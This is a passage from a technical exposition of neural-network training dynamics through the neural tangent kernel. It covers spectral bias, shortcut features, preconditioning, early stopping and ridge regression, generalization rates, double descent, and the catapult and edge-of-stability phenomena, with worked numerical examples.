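The constant term lets training quickly correct an error shared by all inputs, and the next term does the same for errors that are linear in the input. With 1,000 random unit inputs in 50 dimensions, the constant pattern has an eigenvalue of about 160, the 50 linear patterns average about 5, and the remaining eigenvalues average about 0.09. A network trained at a stable step size therefore behaves like a linear model at first, though it can eventually fit much more complicated functions.

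Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, proved this for two-layer networks, whether gradient descent trains one layer or both. When it trains the output layer, the linear model needs one extra feature that depends on the length of the input. The proof holds for widths much smaller than the number of training points, and the network may leave the linear regime later in training.

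They also trained a fully connected and a convolutional network, each with four hidden layers, to distinguish cats from horses in 10,000 shrunken CIFAR-10 images. For the first 1,000 steps, both networks had almost the same test loss as the linear model. After that, the networks began to correct errors that no linear function of the pixels could.

#### Low frequencies

The order is especially clear when the data are spread evenly around a circle, because the kernel then depends only on the angle between two points and the eigenvectors are sines and cosines. In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) found that the eigenvalues of the hidden-layer kernel fall as 1/k², where k is the number of oscillations around the circle. The corresponding calculation for the output-layer kernel gives 1/k⁴. The table gives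 the number of steps until a component of the error shrinks to 1% of its initial size, using 1,000 points and η = 1/λ_max for each kernel.

| Frequency | Output-layer eigenvalue | Steps | Hidden-layer eigenvalue | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.5 | 40 | 56.3 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 1,034 | 7.66 | 73 |
| 8 | 0.051 | 18,276 | 1.66 | 345 |

Training only the output layer therefore fits fine detail much more slowly. Without biases, both kernels have an eigenvalue of zero for every odd frequency from 3 upwards, because σ(z) − σ(−z) = z for the ReLU, so f(x) − f(−x) is always linear in x. Adding biases to the hidden units removes these zero eigenvalues.

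Basri and colleagues measured how long networks took to learn a single frequency k to within 5% error. The time grew as k^1.94 in both a two-layer network with biases and a network with five hidden layers, and as k^2.11 in a residual network with ten. The k² prediction, which came from a two-layer model, therefore also held for deeper networks.

In another experiment, a network learned a sum of two sine waves with frequencies 4 and 14. It fitted the slower wave after 50 passes through the data but needed about 22,000 to fit the whole function. The network learned the slower wave first, as predicted, but the ratio between the two training times was about 440, while the k² rule alone would give only about 12.

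Depth changes how fast a network learns different frequencies. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) found that deep networks, unlike shallow ones, learn frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as 1 to 5.

The kernel's eigenvectors determine the order of learning, so a network learns low frequencies first only if the top eigenvectors are low-frequency functions. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (2026) studies networks that map one function to another and reports a counterexample to low-frequency-first learning. In a dense network with a smooth activation function, all frequencies of the error reached their final level at the same time.

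#### Shortcut features

A large eigenvalue can also belong to a feature that predicts the training labels for the wrong reason. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses a linear network on clustered data. If the cluster centres are at right angles, the eigenvalue for a cluster is the average variance within clusters plus the product of the cluster's share of the data and the squared length of its centre.

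Suppose the variance is 0.1 in each direction, the centres have length 1, and two clusters contain 47.5% and 2.5% of the data. Their eigenvalues are 0.575 and 0.125, so the network learns the larger cluster's feature 4.6 times as fast as the smaller cluster's. The speed reflects how common a feature is in the training set, not whether it will remain useful on other data.

To test this beyond linear networks, Lim and colleagues used images with a known shortcut. In one data set, a small patch appeared in the corner of 95% of the digits 0 to 4 but only 5% of the digits 5 to 9. They split the output of a two-layer convolutional ReLU network into contributions from the NTK's eigenvectors and mapped the pixels each contribution depended on. The leading contributions depended on the patch or, in photographs of land birds and waterbirds, on the background. The proof covers only linear networks,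 and the maps locate a feature in the image but don't measure how fast the network learned it.

### Changing the order by preconditioning

Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by a matrix to even out the speeds. Geifman, Barzilai and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Inductive Bias of Wide Neural Networks*, apply a positive definite n × n matrix S to the residual before computing the weight update. With a fixed kernel, the residual then follows

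r ← (I − ηKS)r.

If S has the same eigenvectors as K and eigenvalues s_i, the speed of each component depends on λ_i s_i instead of λ_i. Choosing S = K⁻¹ makes all the speeds equal. Changing only the largest eigenvalues, which limit the step size, takes less computation. In the two-point example, lowering the eigenvalue of the shared error from 0.8045 to 0.1955 allows a single step of size 5.1 to fit any labels.

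Running this method to convergence gives the same final function as ordinary gradient descent, because the weight updates are still combinations of the gradients at the training points. The functions can differ if training stops before convergence, which matters when the labels are noisy.

Geifman and colleagues tested the method on sine waves around a circle. Without preconditioning, the number of iterations grew roughly as the square of the frequency. With the inverse NTK matrix as S, the number of iterations was nearly constant.

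Other methods precondition the weights by multiplying the gradient by M⁻¹ at each step. The kernel matrix then becomes JM⁻¹Jᵀ, where J is the Jacobian. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) uses this formula to describe several optimisers. Gradient descent has M = I, while Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, has a diagonal M based on recent squared gradients.

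*On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) analyses the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which uses M = JᵀJ + μI with a constant μ > 0. This method changes each eigenvalue λ to λ/(λ + μ). With μ = 0.3408, the two eigenvalues in the 1,000-point example become 0.998 and 0.5, so their ratio falls from 468 to 2. Like the choice of S, this changes the speeds but not the final function.

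A diagonal M generally also changes the final function, because the shortest path to a fit depends on how M weights each direction. Adam also updates M at every step, so no single set of eigenvalues describes the whole run. But M can become almost constant late in training. Adam divides each gradient entry by its recent typical size plus a small constant. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* found that by the end of training, this size was below the constant for more than 93% of the weights in two types of network. For those weights, Adam then behaves much like gradient descent with a fixed step size.

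## What happens to the error on new data?

With a fixed kernel and a step size η below 2/λ_max, the training risk falls at every step, but noise in the labels can make the population risk start to rise long before training ends. As before, each label is the value g(x_i) of a target function plus independent noise with mean zero, now with variance σ². After t steps from zero output, gradient descent has fitted a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ_i)^t of the labels' component along the eigenvector v_i. The update depends on the target and the noise only through their sum, so gradient descent fits the same fraction of each along v_i.

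### Bias and variance at the training inputs

The simplest error to calculate is the one at the training inputs, measured against the noiseless target values instead of the labels. Let g_i be the component of those values along v_i. The expected squared error, summed over the training inputs, is

Σ_i [(1 − ηλ_i)^(2t) g_i² + σ²(1 − (1 − ηλ_i)^t)²].

The first term is the squared bias, which comes from the part of the target that training hasn't fitted yet. The second is the variance, which comes from the noise that training has fitted. If η is at most 1/λ_max, the bias only falls and the variance only rises as training continues.

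Take three training points with eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.01, target components 3, 1 and 0.1, noise variance 0.25 and η = 1:

| Steps | Squared bias | Variance | Error against the target | Squared error on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.01 | 0 | 10.01 | 10.76 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.253 | 1.072 | 1.267 |
| 5 | 0.358 | 0.293 | 0.650 | 0.671 |
| 15 | 0.050 | 0.413 | 0.462 | 0.245 |
| 50 | 0.004 | 0.536 | 0.540 | 0.095 |
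| 500 | < 0.001 | 0.747 | 0.747 | < 0.001 |

The error against the target is lowest at step 15 and then rises towards 0.75, which is the noise variance times the number of points.

Each component has its own best stopping time, when its unfitted fraction has fallen to σ²/(g_i² + σ²). This takes about 15 steps for the second component and 4 for the third, whose target part is much smaller than the noise. All three components must share one stopping time, but this raises the error only slightly here, from 0.453 with the best unfitted fraction for each component to 0.462.

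Early stopping works well in this example because the large target components have large eigenvalues. If we swap the first and third target components, the slowest component contains most of the target and takes about 360 steps. By then training has fitted nearly all the noise in the other two, and the lowest error is 0.743, only slightly below 0.75.

### Early stopping and ridge regression

Ridge regression, which uses the weight penalty ρ‖a‖² from earlier, limits the noise in a different way. It fits a fraction λ_i/(λ_i + ρ) of each component. If we set ρ = 1/(ηt) and write x = ηλ_i t, this fraction is x/(1 + x), while gradient descent with small steps fits 1 − e^(−x):

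| x | Gradient descent | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.909 |

Early stopping and ridge regression both fit components with large eigenvalues almost completely and barely fit those with small eigenvalues. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) use this similarity to bound the error of gradient flow in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*. Since e^(−x) is at most 1/(1 + x), the bias of early stopping is never larger than that of ridge regression. The fraction of each component that early stopping fits is at most 1.2985 times the fraction ridge regression fits, so its variance is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times as large. Its total error is therefore at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression at every t, whatever the target and the eigenvalues.

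The bound applies to the error at the training inputs and to the error in the weights. For new inputs, Ali and his coauthors prove it only on average over targets whose weights have the same variance in every direction. They leave open whether it holds for each target. With the same averaging, early stopping at the best time has between 1 and 1.22 times the risk of ridge regression with the best penalty. In a simulation with 500 data points and 1,000 Gaussian features, the lowest risk with early stopping was 1.0036 times the lowest risk with ridge regression.

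In the three-component example, ridge regression reaches its lowest error, 0.466, at ρ ≈ 0.031, close to early stopping's 0.462. The rule ρ = 1/(ηt) gives ρ ≈ 0.067 at step 15, so it matches the two methods only roughly.

### Inputs outside the training set

At a new input x, the prediction is K(x, X)K⁻¹f_t, the kernel interpolation of the current training predictions. It can be wrong even without noise, because n training values don't determine the target at every other input.

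To describe this error, replace the kernel matrix by an average over the data distribution. An eigenfunction e_j satisfies E[k(x, x') e_j(x')] = μ_j e_j(x), where x' is a random input, and for large n the leading eigenvalues of K are close to nμ_j. Jacot, Spadaro and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Alignment Risk Estimator*, calculate which of these components ridge regression recovers from n random training points. On average it recovers a fraction of about μ_j/(μ_j + ϑ), where the threshold ϑ solves

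ϑ = ρ/n + (ϑ/n) Σ_j μ_j/(μ_j + ϑ).

For example, let μ_j = 1/j² and n = 100. With ρ = 1, the threshold is 0.0116, so the fit recovers about half of the ninth component and less of each later one. As ρ goes to zero, the threshold falls only to 0.00024, which is about μ_64. These figures are estimates because the error bounds are tight only when ρ is much larger than the sum of the μ_j.

The same analysis gives an estimate of the population risk that requires no held-out data:

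n · yᵀ(K + ρI)⁻²y / (tr (K + ρI)⁻¹)².

The proofs assume that the data behave like Gaussian data in certain averages. In experiments on 2,000 images of the digits 7 and 9 and on 1,000 simulated particle collisions, the estimate closely followed the measured risk across several penalties and kernel widths.

### How the risk falls with more data

Two conditions determine how quickly the population risk approaches its minimum σ². The eigenvalue-decay condition, also called the capacity condition, is μ_j ≤ C j^(−1/γ) for some γ between 0 and 1, so a smaller γ means faster decay. The smoothness condition, or source condition, is that

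Σ_j g_j²/μ_j^(2r)

is finite, where g_j is now the target's component along e_j. A larger r requires the target to have less weight on the small eigenvalues. At r = ½, the target has a finite norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space.

Let T = nηt, the number of steps times the step size for the average loss. By step t, gradient descent has fitted most of each component with μ_j above 1/T. There are at most about T^γ of these, and each adds about σ²/n of noise. The smoothness condition limits the unfitted part of the target to order T^(−2r). The excess risk, which is the population risk minus σ², is therefore of order

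T^(−2r) + σ²T^γ/n.

The two terms balance at T = n^(1/(2r+γ)), which gives an excess risk of order n^(−2r/(2r+γ)). When r = γ = ½, T is about 100 for 1,000 training points, and the excess risk falls as n^(−2/3), so a tenfold reduction takes about 32 times as much data.

In *On the Saturation Effects of Spectral Algorithms in Large Dimensions*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues credit this rate for early-stopped gradient flow to Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007) and later work. The rate is minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a better worst-case rate over the targets that satisfy the condition. Ridge regression has the same rate up to r = 1, but its rate doesn't improve for smoother targets. For a large eigenvalue, the unfitted fraction is about ρ/λ_i under ridge regression and e^(−λ_i/ρ), which is far smaller, under gradient flow. With γ = ½ and r = 2, the rate is n^(−0.80) for ridge regression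 and n^(−0.89) for gradient flow.

High-dimensional data make the rate slow. For inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, the NTK of a two-layer ReLU network has γ = (d − 1)/d. With d = 10 and r = ½, the excess risk falls as n^(−0.53), so reducing it tenfold takes about 79 times as much data.

The choice of trained layers affects the training time more than it affects this rate. On a circle, the eigenvalues fall as 1/k² for the hidden layer and 1/k⁴ for the output layer, so γ is ½ and ¼ respectively. A target with r = ½ for the hidden-layer kernel has r = ¼ for the output-layer kernel, because its components are the same but the eigenvalues are smaller. The rate is n^(−2/3) in both cases, but the balancing value of T is n^(2/3) for the hidden layer and n^(4/3) for the output layer.

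### Choosing when to stop

The best stopping time depends on r, γ and σ², which are usually unknown. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, give a rule that uses only the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix and an estimate of the noise variance. In terms of the total loss, training continues as long as

σ² Σ_i min(1, ηλ_i t) ≤ 1/(4e²ηt).

The left side estimates the variance by counting the components that training has fitted, with partly fitted components counted as fractions. The right side is proportional to the largest possible squared bias for a target of norm at most 1. The rule reaches the minimax rate for such targets if the eigenvalues decay as a power law. For a kernel with only m nonzero eigenvalues, such as the output-layer kernel of a network with m hidden units, the excess risk is of order σ²m/n if the target lies in the span of the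 m features.

Raskutti and colleagues tested the rule on a V-shaped target with equally spaced inputs and noise of variance 1. With more than 50 data points, the rule had a lower error than holding out half the data to choose the stopping time. It also beat Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates the error from the training residuals and the noise variance. They warn that their rule might be less robust than the other two if the target isn't in the assumed space.

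The guarantee concerns the rate, and its constants can be conservative. In the three-component example, the target's squared norm is Σ_i g_i²/λ_i = 20. After we rescale the problem so that the target has norm 1, the rule stops when ηt is about 2, where the error is still roughly twice the minimum it reaches at ηt = 15.

### How many random features are enough

These rates are for a given kernel. Approximating the whole infinite-width kernel matrix with random features requires a width well above n, but good predictions require a far smaller width, because early stopping and ridge regression make little use of the components with small eigenvalues.

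Wang (2026), in *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions*, restates a result of Rudi and Rosasco (2017) for ridge regression. For r between ½ and 1, random features match the rate of the exact kernel if their number is at least of order

n^((1 + γ(2r − 1))/(2r + γ)),

up to a logarithmic factor. In the slowest case that this covers, γ = 1 and r = ½, this is √n, or 100 features for 10,000 training points before constants and logarithms. With γ = r = ½ it is n^(2/3), or about 460. Faster eigenvalue decay increases the requirement because the exact kernel then has a better rate to match.

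Choosing the distribution of the hidden weights to suit the data can further reduce the number of features needed. With γ = r = ½, the number drops in the most favourable case to n^(1/3), or about 22, which is of the same order as the number of components the fit recovers.

For rougher targets, with r below ½, Wang requires n^(1/(2r+γ)) features when the weights come from the original distribution. If 2r + γ is less than 1, this number exceeds n, so random features no longer save any computation. Wang also proves the same rates for heavy-tailed noise with a finite third moment, but the guarantee then requires a larger data set.

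The theorems assume bounded features. Random cosines satisfy this, but ReLU units with Gaussian weights don't. Rescaling every hidden weight vector to length √d makes the ReLU features bounded without changing the infinite-width kernel, because the length of a Gaussian vector is independent of its direction.

The best penalty again depends on the unknown r and γ. Wang, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Regularization for Random Features*, choose a penalty by comparing the fits at neighbouring penalties and prove that this reaches the best rate up to logarithmic factors. In one of their examples, five-fold cross-validation over 16 penalties required 80 fits and gave an average test error of 0.694, against 0.677 for the best of the 16.

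### The peak where width equals sample size

Without early stopping or a penalty, adding hidden units can make predictions much worse before it makes them better. When the width m is close to the number of training points n, the network can only just fit every label. Some eigenvalues of K are then close to zero, and fitting the noise along their eigenvectors requires very large weights.

The effect is easy to calculate if the features are independent standard normal numbers. At a new input, the noise in the labels then adds an expected squared error of σ²m/(n − m − 1) when m is below n − 1, and σ²n/(m − n − 1) when m is above n + 1. For 1,000 training points:

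| Features | Added error from noise |
|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0σ² |
| 900 | 9.1σ² |
| 990 | 110σ² |
| 1,010 | 111σ² |
| 1,100 | 10.1σ² |
| 2,000 | 1.0σ² |
| 10,000 | 0.11σ² |

This pattern is called double descent, because the population risk can fall, rise to a peak near m = n and then fall again. Mei and Montanari studied it for random features. With random ReLU features, the error from noise levels off at large widths to the value for the infinite-width kernel, whereas in the table it vanishes.

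Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, show the same peak in polynomial regression. They fit noisy samples of smooth functions with Legendre polynomials and increase the number of polynomials past the number of samples. The test error depends strongly on the number of polynomials below the peak. Well above the peak, it depends little on their number but does depend on their relative scale, because gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest weights. With the usual scaling, low-degree polynomials need smaller weights, so they account for most of the fit and the high-degree ones fit the noise.

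Early stopping largely removes the peak. At convergence, a component with eigenvalue λ_i adds σ²/λ_i to the expected squared error of the weights, and this term grows without limit as λ_i approaches zero. After t small steps, the component adds σ²(1 − e^(−ηλ_i t))²/λ_i, which is at most about 0.41σ²ηt. The components that cause the peak are also the slowest to train, so a run of ordinary length may not fit them.

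### Networks with trained hidden layers

When a network's hidden layers are trained, an error guarantee also requires a bound on how far the network departs from its kernel during training. *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression* (Yang and Li, 2024) proves such a guarantee for a two-layer ReLU network in which gradient descent trains only the hidden layer. With early stopping, the network's excess risk falls at the same rate as that of gradient descent with the NTK. The target must have a bounded norm in the NTK's function space, but the inputs can have any continuous distribution on a bounded set.

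For power-law eigenvalues, the required width is of order d^(5/2) n^(12.5/(1+γ)). With 1,000 training points and γ = ½, the second factor is 10²⁵. This still improves on some earlier proofs, which required at least n²⁴, or 10⁷².

*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the kernel rate to ReLU networks with L hidden layers, all of them trained. The result holds for both full and stochastic gradient descent, provided that 2r + γ > 1. For full gradient descent with r = γ = ½, the width must be at least of order L¹⁴n¹⁰. With 1,000 data points, n¹⁰ is 10³⁰, although training takes only about 100 steps.

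The proof goes from the trained network to the target in four stages, passing through the network's linearisation, gradient descent with the finite-width kernel, and gradient descent with the infinite-width kernel. The third stage, between the two kernels, requires a width of order n¹⁰. Its bound is T⁴ times the squared difference between the kernels, and Zhou and colleagues bound that squared difference by a multiple of m^(−1/3), where m is the width. With T = 100 and an excess risk of about 0.01, m has to be around 10³⁰. For two-layer networks, Yang and Li prove that the squared difference is only of order d(log m)/m, so the same calculation gives a width of about 10¹⁰ for this stage, before the factors of d and log m.

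These widths are sufficient for the proofs, but there is no evidence that networks need them. The theorems show only that a sufficiently wide network does as well as its kernel, not that training the hidden layers ever gives a better rate.

### Why a large step can help

When the step size η is above 2/(λ_min + λ_max), the error component that shrinks slowest is the one with the largest eigenvalue instead of the smallest. The step size therefore also affects which errors remain when training stops. Beugnot and colleagues use this to explain how a large step can improve predictions even though it takes longer to reach a given training loss.

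Suppose that training stops at a small loss L and the remaining residual lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. The residual's squared length is 2L, and the squared distance from the weights to their final values, which fit all the labels, is 2L/λ. For the same loss, the weights are therefore much closer to their final values when the residual lies along the top eigenvector than when it lies along the bottom one.

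In the two-point example with the output-layer kernel, take the labels 1 and 0 and stop when the loss is below 0.01:

| Step size | Steps | Final loss | Squared distance of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.0077 | 0.079 |
| 2.4 | 23 | 0.0092 | 0.023 |

The large step takes almost three times as long and ends with a slightly higher loss, but it brings the weights much closer to those of the fully trained network. That distance limits how far the prediction at any input can be from the fully trained network's. For unit inputs, the difference is at most 0.20 with the small step and 0.11 with the large one.

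In the general theorem, κ_T = λ_max/λ_min is the condition number of the training loss, and κ_U is that of the quadratic function that measures the test error. If both runs stop at about the same training loss, the test error with the large step is at most 34κ_U/κ_T times that with the small step. The large step is therefore guaranteed to help only if κ_T is more than 34 times κ_U. This can happen in classification when a clear margin separates the classes. The classification error then depends on the distance between the functions in the kernel's Hilbert space, for which κ_U = 1.

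The theorem also requires that the minimiser of the training loss have a small test error compared with the loss at which training stops. This condition can fail when the labels are noisy, and a large step may then increase the test error because it fits the small-eigenvalue components first. In the three-component example at the start of this section, the lowest error is 0.462 with a step size of η = 1, reached after 15 steps, and 0.544 with η = 1.9, reached after 28 steps. With the larger step, training has fitted nearly all the noise in the second component by the time the largest target component settles.

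## What happens when the step size exceeds the bound?

If the hidden weights are frozen, the kernel never changes. So with squared loss and a step size above 2/λ_max, any error along the kernel's top eigenvector keeps growing, as in the two-point example with η = 2.6.

If gradient descent also trains the hidden weights, a growing error moves them, which changes the kernel. If its largest eigenvalue falls below 2/η, the error starts to shrink and training recovers.

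### A network whose kernel can shrink

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, work this out for the exactly solvable model from earlier. In vector form, the model's output on the single training input is f = m^(-1/2) a·w, where a and w contain the output and hidden weights of the m units. They set the label to 0, so the residual is f and the loss is f²/2. The kernel is the single number λ = (‖a‖² + ‖w‖²)/m, which starts near 2 for standard normal weights.

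One step of gradient descent subtracts ηm^(-1/2) f w from a and ηm^(-1/2) f a from w. Multiplying out the new inner product and the new squared lengths gives

f_{t+1} = (1 − ηλ_t + η²f_t²/m) f_t,

λ_{t+1} = λ_t − (ηf_t²/m)(4 − ηλ_t).

Both equations are exact at every width. The first is the fixed-kernel update with one extra term, which arises because a and w change in the same step. The second shows that λ falls when ηλ is below 4 and rises when it is above 4. When m is large and the starting output is of ordinary size, this leads to three cases.

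If η is below 2/λ_0, the factor 1 − ηλ_0 lies between −1 and 1, so f shrinks to zero within a number of steps that doesn't depend on m. Over that time λ changes only by an amount of order 1/m. This is the linear regime, which Lewkowycz and colleagues call the lazy phase.

If η is between 2/λ_0 and 4/λ_0, f at first changes sign and grows at every step, as it would with a fixed kernel. λ barely moves during this time because its change is proportional to f²/m, but the change is no longer small once f is of order √m. Every step lowers λ by at least (ηf_t²/m)(4 − ηλ_0), and λ cannot become negative because it is a sum of squares, so the sum of f_t² over all steps is at most mλ_0/(η(4 − ηλ_0)). Because this sum is finite, f_t must go to zero. Unless a step lands exactly on zero, λ must also end no higher than 2/η, because otherwise small errors would grow again. Lewkowycz and colleagues call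 this the catapult phase.

If η is above 4/λ_0, λ rises along with f, and training diverges.

For example, take m = 1,000, λ_0 = 2, f_0 = 1 and η = 1.2. A fixed kernel would require η to be below 1, so λ has to fall below 2/1.2 = 1.667. The first step gives f_1 = 1 − 2.4 + 0.00144 = −1.399 and λ_1 = 2 − 0.0012 × 1.6 = 1.998. Further steps give:

| Step | f | λ | Loss | Loss if λ stayed at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
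| 0 | 1.00 | 2.000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.95 | 1.994 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 3.72 | 1.973 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 6.51 | 1.895 | 21.2 | 28.3 |
| 8 | 8.53 | 1.671 | 36.3 | 109 |
| 9 | −7.68 | 1.497 | 29.5 | 213 |
| 10 | 5.46 | 1.341 | 14.9 | 418 |
| 12 | 1.52 | 1.227 | 1.2 | 1,607 |
| 16 | 0.07 | 1.218 | 0.002 | 23,717 |

The loss rises to 73 times its starting value before it falls. λ drops below the limit of 1.667 at step 9 and keeps falling to 1.218, because f is still large at that point.

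A wider network also goes through this phase, but the number of steps increases with log m, because the output has to grow from order 1 to order √m and grows by a roughly constant factor per step. The total change in λ doesn't shrink as m grows. This doesn't contradict the theorems on constant kernels, because they assume a smaller step size or a fixed training time.

With several inputs and arbitrary labels, the residual first aligns with the top eigenvector of the kernel matrix, because its component along that eigenvector grows fastest. After that, λ_max and the error along this eigenvector approximately follow the same two equations.

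### The three phases in deep networks

Lewkowycz and colleagues then tested whether networks with nonlinear units have the same phases. They trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with squared loss and random batches, and defined λ_0 as the largest eigenvalue of the empirical NTK at the start of training. In a ReLU network with three hidden layers of width 2,048, trained on MNIST, the largest eigenvalue stayed constant when the step size η was below 2/λ_0. When η was between 2/λ_0 and 4/λ_0, the eigenvalue fell below 2/η, and the loss rose for fewer than ten steps before falling.

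ReLU networks of several kinds trained successfully with step sizes up to about 12/λ_0 instead of 4/λ_0, while the limit for a network with hyperbolic tangent units was closer to 4/λ_0. Lewkowycz and colleagues suggest that ReLU units may provide a second way of reducing the curvature, but they don't identify it.

After the catapult, the kernel can become nearly constant again. A fixed kernel then describes the rest of training, but it differs from the kernel at initialization. In one test on 512 MNIST images, a network linearised at its starting weights failed at step sizes above 2/λ_0, as expected. The same network linearised after ten steps matched the full network's accuracy at step sizes up to about 4/λ_0.

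### Sharpness that rises to the limit

A step size can also satisfy the bound at the start of training and violate it later. Cohen and colleagues found that this usually happens in full-batch training, because the sharpness tends to rise while it is below 2/η, which they call progressive sharpening. They report values for the average loss, but that choice doesn't affect whether the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

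In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 hyperbolic tangent units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a step size of 0.01. The sharpness rose to 2/0.01 = 200. The weights then began to make increasingly large oscillations along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, and after about 215 more steps the loss jumped. A quadratic loss would have kept growing, but this loss came back down and continued to fall over the long run, with many short increases, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability.

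Lowering the step size η during training shows that 2/η limits the rise in sharpness. When η was cut from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped near 300. Kopitkov and Indelman (2020) had already seen the largest eigenvalue of the NTK level off at 2/η in training with squared loss.

Cohen and colleagues numerically approximated gradient flow for a VGG network with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 and saw the sharpness rise from 6.3 to 2,227.6. If the loss is summed over the 50,000 images instead of averaged, the rise is from about 315,000 to 111 million. To stay below the limit throughout, gradient descent would need a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, it finished in 329 steps.

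That step size is almost exactly 1/λ_max at the start of training, the value that LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter recommended. The initial curvature therefore gave a good step size here, although the bound stopped holding soon after training began. In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, recomputing the curvature and setting η to 1/λ_max at every step made training slower, because the step size had to shrink as the sharpness rose.

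Sharpening is weaker in wider networks, as the theory of the linear regime predicts. It is also weaker in shallow networks and on small or easy data sets, where a step size below the limit can be practical.

The solvable model doesn't reproduce the edge of stability. In the example above, λ ended at 1.218, far below the limit of 1.667, whereas deep networks stay close to the limit. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, attribute the difference to depth. They study the loss ½(1 − xyzw)² of a network with four layers and one weight in each, starting with x = z and y = w. Every point with xy = 1 fits the label, and the sharpness there is 2(x² + y²), which can take any value from 4 upwards. With η = 0.2, a wide range of starting points led to a sharpness between 9.9 and 10, just below 2/η. Zhu and colleagues prove a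 similar result for very small step sizes, using higher-order terms that two-layer models lack.

### Why the sharpness stops at 2/η

A quadratic approximation of the loss has constant curvature, so it cannot explain why the sharpness stops rising. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, show that one more term is enough. Let S be the sharpness and u the top eigenvector of the Hessian, with length 1. If the weights are displaced by a distance x along u, the gradient is approximately

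∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S.

The second term makes the weights oscillate along u. The third is ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness. It points the same way on both sides of the oscillation, so every step also moves the weights in the direction that lowers the sharpness, and this effect is stronger when the oscillation is larger.

Let y = S − 2/η be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds the limit. The step then changes x and y approximately as follows:

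x ← −(1 + ηy)x,

y ← y + η(α − ½βx²).

Here α = −∇L·∇S is the rate at which ordinary training raises the sharpness, and β = ‖∇S‖². While x is small, y rises steadily. Once y is positive, x grows exponentially. When x exceeds √(2α/β), the sharpness starts to fall. After the sharpness drops below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle starts again.

With infinitesimal steps, these are the equations of a predator–prey model, and the size of the cycle has a closed form. If α = β = 1, η = 0.01, and the oscillation has size 0.1 when the sharpness first reaches 200, then the oscillation grows to about 3.8 while the sharpness moves between about 198 and 202.

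Training continues as usual in the directions that don't affect x or y. Damian and colleagues prove that gradient descent stays close, for a limited number of steps, to a path that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The loss never rises along this path, and the oscillation adds about x²/η to the loss of gradient descent itself. The predictions closely matched the training of a fully connected network and a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and of a small transformer on a text classification task. In these experiments, the oscillation settled at √(2α/β) after a few cycles.

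The theory assumes that only one eigenvalue has reached the limit. In practice, several often do, and their oscillations interact in ways that can be chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore describe only the average path of the weights. For a single unstable eigenvalue, it follows

dθ/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

where σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. Only one value, σ² = 2α/β, holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η, and it is the square of the size at which the oscillation settled in the earlier experiments. For several eigenvalues, a matrix of variances and covariances replaces σ², and a similar condition determines it. When no eigenvalue is at the limit, the equation reduces to gradient flow.

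In a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10 with squared loss, one eigenvalue reached the limit at about step 2,900 and a second at about step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to the actual weights throughout, while gradient flow moved away after the first eigenvalue reached the limit. The loss along the central flow always falls, but more slowly than under gradient flow from the same weights, because the central flow omits the part of each step that would raise the sharpness.

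The step size affects the speed of training and the path of the weights. A larger step covers more distance but keeps the weights in a region with lower curvature. The derivation isn't rigorous, and the approximation becomes less accurate at very large step sizes and after large jumps in the loss, which are more common with cross-entropy.

### Where the rise comes from

Both theories take the rise in sharpness as given. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, looks for a reason why training should reach 2/η from any starting point. Let d_t be the change in the weights at step t, and let q_t be a weighted average of the curvature along that step. A gradient step changes the loss by exactly

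−½‖d_t‖²(2/η − q_t).

Adding up all the steps from 0 to T and dividing by E = Σ_t ‖d_t‖² shows that the average of q_t, weighted by ‖d_t‖², equals

2/η − 2(L_0 − L_T)/E.

The loss can fall only by a limited amount, so if the weights keep moving and E grows without bound, the average curvature must approach 2/η. Litman confirmed this with four step sizes over 4,000 training steps.

The argument doesn't explain why E should become large. With very small steps, E is close to η(L_0 − L_T), so the two terms nearly cancel and the formula gives little information about the curvature. For a linear model with a stable step size, E stays finite, and the average never reaches 2/η. The formula therefore explains why a network that keeps oscillating must do so at a curvature of 2/η, but not why its sharpness rises.

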